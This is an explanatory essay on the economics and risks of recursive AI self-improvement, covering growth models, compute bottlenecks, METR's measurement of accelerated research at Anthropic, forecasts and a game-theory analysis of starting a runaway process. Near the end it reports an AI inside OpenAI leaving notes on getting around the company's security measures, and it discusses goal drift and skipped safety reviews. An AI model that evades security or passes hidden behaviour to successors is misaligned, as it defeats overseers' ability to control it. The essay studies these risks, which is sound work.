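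*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of runaway growth. In an "intelligence explosion", capabilities become infinite in a finite time. In a "self-sustaining acceleration", AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. Physical limits rule out an intelligence explosion in this sense, but they allow a self-sustaining acceleration to continue for a while. *From AGI to ASI* notes that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve and slows long before it could become infinite. Nobody knows where on that curve AI research would slow down.

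AI could also be dangerous without any acceleration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people may struggle to control systems that are widespread enough or make important decisions, even if those systems don't surpass them in every field. It cautions that evidence of severe disruption isn't evidence of extinction, which would require several further steps.

### When gains make further gains easier

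Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps researchers, human or AI, to find the next. A simple growth model shows why this matters. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation. Suppose A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^p

The constant k depends on the number of researchers and computers, which stay fixed. The exponent p is an *elasticity*, so a 1% increase in A changes the rate of improvement by about p%. If p is 1, A doubles at regular intervals. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

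If p is 0.5, improvements get harder to find, and each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last. A never stops growing, but ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, take about 75 years. If p is 1.5, each doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 3.3 years. The formula fits infinitely many doublings into the first 3.42 years, so in reality some limit would have to apply.

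Cunningham and colleagues report that p is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required more and more research. AI adds a second feedback loop, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help improve the algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself only if the combined elasticity of the two loops is above 1.

They estimate the strength of this feedback from past progress. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has come with about a doubling of effort. A doubling of efficiency also raises a model's score by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort without more people or computers, which is about 15% more effort per point.

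Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual benefit is 9% per point. Between early 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, and its engineers went from seeing no clear benefit to reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. At 9% per point, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by just under half, so people and computers have to supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But they think the benefit per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

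### Acceleration that ends

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same threshold with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how much an increase in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 1.5, and gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If a is 3 and the other values stay the same, R is 0.75, and gains shrink with each cycle.

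The length of the cycle limits how fast the gains can grow. If R is 1.5 and each improvement takes half a year to feed back into research, gains can multiply by at most 2.25 (1.5²) in a year, however many researchers or computers the developer has.

Heavy research spending alone can make progress fast even when R is below 1, and progress can look ordinary when R has just risen above 1. R may later fall below 1 again as the remaining improvements become harder to find.

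Burtsev's simulations include a fixed ceiling on capability. They place human-level AI halfway between today's systems and the ceiling, and superintelligence 80% of the way there:

| Feedback | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Weak; R always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Moderate; R slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
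| Very strong | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose values of a, χ and σ to illustrate different outcomes, and nobody has measured them, so these times aren't forecasts. But the ceiling is the same in every row, so knowing that improvement must eventually stop isn't enough to determine whether the change from human-level AI to superintelligence would take decades or months.

The threshold may apply to a whole industry rather than to one laboratory. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further gains 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

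An acceleration could also stop because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost by 45%, and making it free would reduce the total by only 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that stops this way a "growth spurt". They also think AI progress may accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, before it accelerates on the wider range of tasks the economy depends on.

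### Can AI researchers replace computing power?

AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and computing power, σ (not Burtsev's σ). It is above 1 if labour can largely replace computing power and below 1 if each needs the other.

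Suppose the two inputs start out equally important, and AI increases research labour a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, total research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much computing power the companies used per employee as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. In their first model, σ is 2.58, which means labour can readily replace computing power. In that case, a software-driven explosion is possible if the feedback is also strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

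Their second model counts experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even though computation became cheaper. This model gives an estimate of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

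Which model is right can't be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumes that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, and they warn that the second model's estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. The first model also has a problem, because its estimate changes when they control for the size of training runs, and it shouldn't.

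Algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers might keep finding better algorithms that nobody could run at the scale where they are useful. But researchers may have found such algorithms mainly because they were looking for methods that worked at large scale.

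*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets computing limits aside and examines when AI can replace human research labour. It distinguishes progress that makes AI labour cheaper from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, cheaper AI labour helps less and less as long as people still have to do some of them.

### What has happened at Anthropic

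The best outside measurement of such a loop so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

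The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

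METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

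People were still directing the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant. Staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort had really doubled, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold would require the newer model to be no more than about 4.5 points better. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and doing their own tasks faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor if experiments still take as long.

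Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. This shows how much more OpenAI was relying on AI, but not how much faster its research became. In a test at Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This suggests that AI is getting better at choosing what to try, as well as at writing code.

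None of these measurements shows that improvement is unlimited, or even that the feedback sustains itself. A company that doubles its rate of progress and then stays at that rate isn't in a runaway process. To detect a runaway process, Burtsev would measure whether each increase in AI's research ability produces a larger one in the next cycle.

### What might stop it, and who expects that

Researchers who doubt that AI will soon improve itself without people often cite the difficulty of verifying improvements. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI. Yang said that people still had to choose which part of the code to improve, and that AI was too poor at judging its own results. If a system can't tell whether a change is good, self-improvement may stop after one round. Chen and colleagues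 add that better tests would solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to decide which questions are worth testing.

Verification may be a weaker barrier inside a company than in a closed system, because a company can train a small model, measure the result and repeat the experiment. Imperfect judgement may then only make research more expensive. Verification would be a larger obstacle for goals that are hard to measure, such as good research taste or safe behaviour.

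Computing power, data and politics could also slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR, however, saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It had low confidence in that finding because it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

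Schmidhuber doesn't treat the difficulty of building a Gödel machine as a reason to expect slow progress. He told Schlak that the only limits on self-improving AI are the speed of light and the available computing power. He expects the largest gains when robots can operate the tools and machines people use now, because they could then build more robots. He calls this self-improving hardware the ultimate form of scaling. Such hardware would let the supply of computers grow, but factories and power plants take much longer to build than software.

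Forecasts vary widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic progress. In July 2026, Jeff Clune, whose company is trying to build self-improving AI, estimated a 10% chance of success within two years and 50% within five. After METR's report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He thinks it would probably kill everyone if it happened that quickly, but that governments or the companies could still stop it.

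The extrapolation assumes that a roughly year-long trend will continue, and METR's wide range of estimates makes that uncertain. Arguing that fast self-improvement would lead to extinction also requires a separate argument about what the resulting systems would do. METR treats the two questions separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research.

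### The choice to start

A runaway process also depends on someone deciding to start it. Conitzer analyses this decision as a game between two companies or countries. Each player gains 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, but each start causes both players an expected loss of r.

If the losses add up, starting changes a player's result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. When r is ¼, both start and each ends up with ½. When r is ¾, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both start and each ends up with −½, although each would have had 0 if neither had started. When r is 1½, neither has a reason to start.

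The losses may not add together, for example if self-improving AI either always destroys civilisation or never does. In that case, a second player starting adds no danger. With r at 1½, a player whose rival has already started gets −½ by joining in and −1½ by holding back. It is therefore stable for both players to start, but it is also stable for neither to start, and both are better off that way. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well do so too, but neither would want to if they lived there alone.

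Because r is an expected loss, it can be large even if a runaway process is unlikely. For example, a 10% chance of losing 15 gives an r of 1.5. So trying runaway improvement may not be sensible even if it will probably fail. These numbers are illustrative, and Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the possible outcomes well enough to estimate the real ones.

### What happens to the goal

Giving up proof also removes the Gödel machine's protection for its goal, a protection that held only if its axioms were true and the goal was well chosen. If a system instead accepts changes because they raise a test score, its goal could shift in ways the tests don't measure, and the changed system would then help design its successor. So this practical alternative may be just as capable of rapid improvement as the ideal, but less likely to keep its original purpose.

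Schlak describes a possible warning sign: Reuters cited several sources who said an AI inside OpenAI had left notes on how future versions could get around the company's security measures. The report suggests that one version could pass unwanted behaviour on to the next without changing any code, though it doesn't show that the AI had a lasting goal.

Some researchers hope that AI will do the necessary safety research as fast as it improves itself. Conitzer objects that if people hand this research over to AI completely, building that AI will be their last safety work, so they have to get it right. He points out that in the past two years, leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure that researchers don't seem to have clearly foreseen.

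Faster development also leaves people less time to find such failures. Suppose a company takes six months to develop each successor and three months to review it for safety. If AI cuts development to six weeks, the review becomes the slowest step. Dropping it would let the company produce a new version every six weeks instead of about every four and a half months.
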